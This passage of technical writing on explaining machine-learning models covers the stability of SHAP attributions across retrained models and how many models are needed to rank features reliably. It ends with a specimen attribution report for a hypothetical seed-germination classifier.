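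Caraker and colleagues derive that averaging over M models leaves a variance of v/M, assuming the models are independent. This assumption holds for seed variation when the training data stay fixed. In their simulation with strongly correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which feature pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Bootstrapping the SHAP calculation for a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because bootstrapping doesn't change the model.

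They also calculate how many models are needed to keep the chance of a reversal at 5%. If two features' attributions differ on average by Δ, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ between models, the number is

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

Ranking two features whose attributions differ by half a standard deviation requires 11 models. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" in the tumour data differ by only about 0.15 standard deviations, so ranking them requires about 120. For features this close, reporting a tie is more sensible than training another hundred models. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only while important pairs remain unclear. They estimate this would take about 12 models on average.

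*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) averages attributions across explainers instead of across models. The gain again depends on how much the attributions differ.

Averaging attributions across models keeps any error that all the models share. If every model relies on snow to recognise wolves, the average will highlight the snow just as strongly. For the same reason, agreement within a Rashomon set doesn't rule out a shortcut.

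Attributions averaged across a group of models may not describe the deployed model. Suppose half of the retrained spam filters use only "free" and half use only "prize". The average gives both words equal importance, which is not true of any of the filters. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own attributions with a warning that they are unstable.

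Another solution is to deploy the whole group and predict with its average score. With SHAP or integrated gradients, the average of the models' attributions then exactly equals the attribution of the average score, provided that every model uses the same baseline and the attributions are averaged with their signs.

### A specimen report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the features, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, the sampling method, the axioms satisfied, the random seeds, sanity checks, measures of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. The checklist doesn't include the accuracy ceiling or a chance baseline for false positives, both of which a report on a weak classifier also needs.

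The example below adds them. It describes a hypothetical neural network that predicts whether a seed will germinate. Its inputs include temperature, moisture, light and the seed's age, which are all known to affect germination. The other eight inputs are columns of random numbers added for the evaluation. About half of the seeds germinate.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model and explainer | One network trained on 6,000 seeds; sampled SHAP with 200 background examples; attributions explain the score for "germinates" |
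| Ground truth | Task ground truth: the four real variables are relevant and the eight random columns are not |
| Accuracy | 70% on 4,000 test seeds (95% interval: 68.6% to 71.4%) |
| Estimated ceiling | 72%, give or take 2 points, from 200 sets of conditions tried on 50 seeds each |
| Share of possible improvement | 91%, but anything from about 80% to 100% is plausible |
| Attribution variance | 10 bootstrap training sets, 5 seeds each, 3 SHAP runs per network: training data 74%, seed 18%, explainer 8% |
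| Stability of the ranking | Temperature and moisture, ranked first and second, change places in 31% of the retrained networks |
| False positives | 13% of total absolute attribution is on the random columns; an even spread would give 67%, and a network trained on shuffled labels gives 66% |
| AUROC | 0.95; 0.51 with shuffled labels |
| Uncertain inputs | Attributions flagged for the 10% of seeds on which the retrained networks disagree most; 29% of attribution there is on the random columns |
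| Does the network use the right features? | Yes. Swapping in another seed's values for the four real variables changes 48% of predictions; doing so for the eight random columns changes 6% |
| Do the highest-ranked features matter to the network? | Yes. Swapping the top two changes 40% of predictions; swapping two random features changes 15% |
| Does SHAP work on a known model? | Yes. The same kind of network, trained to 99% accuracy on a rule with two known variables, gives an AUROC of 0.97 |
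| Conclusion | The network relies mainly on the four real variables, and SHAP identifies them well. The data don't settle whether temperature or moisture matters more. Flagged attributions should not be used to explain individual seeds |

The last three questions are from the decision table for separating a failing classifier from a failing explainer. Here the attribution scores are good, and the answers make it unlikely that this is an accident. The 70% accuracy is no reason to discard the attributions, because most of the errors come from chance differences between seeds.

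If the estimated ceiling were 90%, the same accuracy would mean that the network had achieved only half of the possible improvement over guessing. It might have missed an important combination of conditions, such as an effect of light that appears only in dry soil. A low attribution for light would still describe the network, but a grower couldn't conclude from it that light hardly affects germination.
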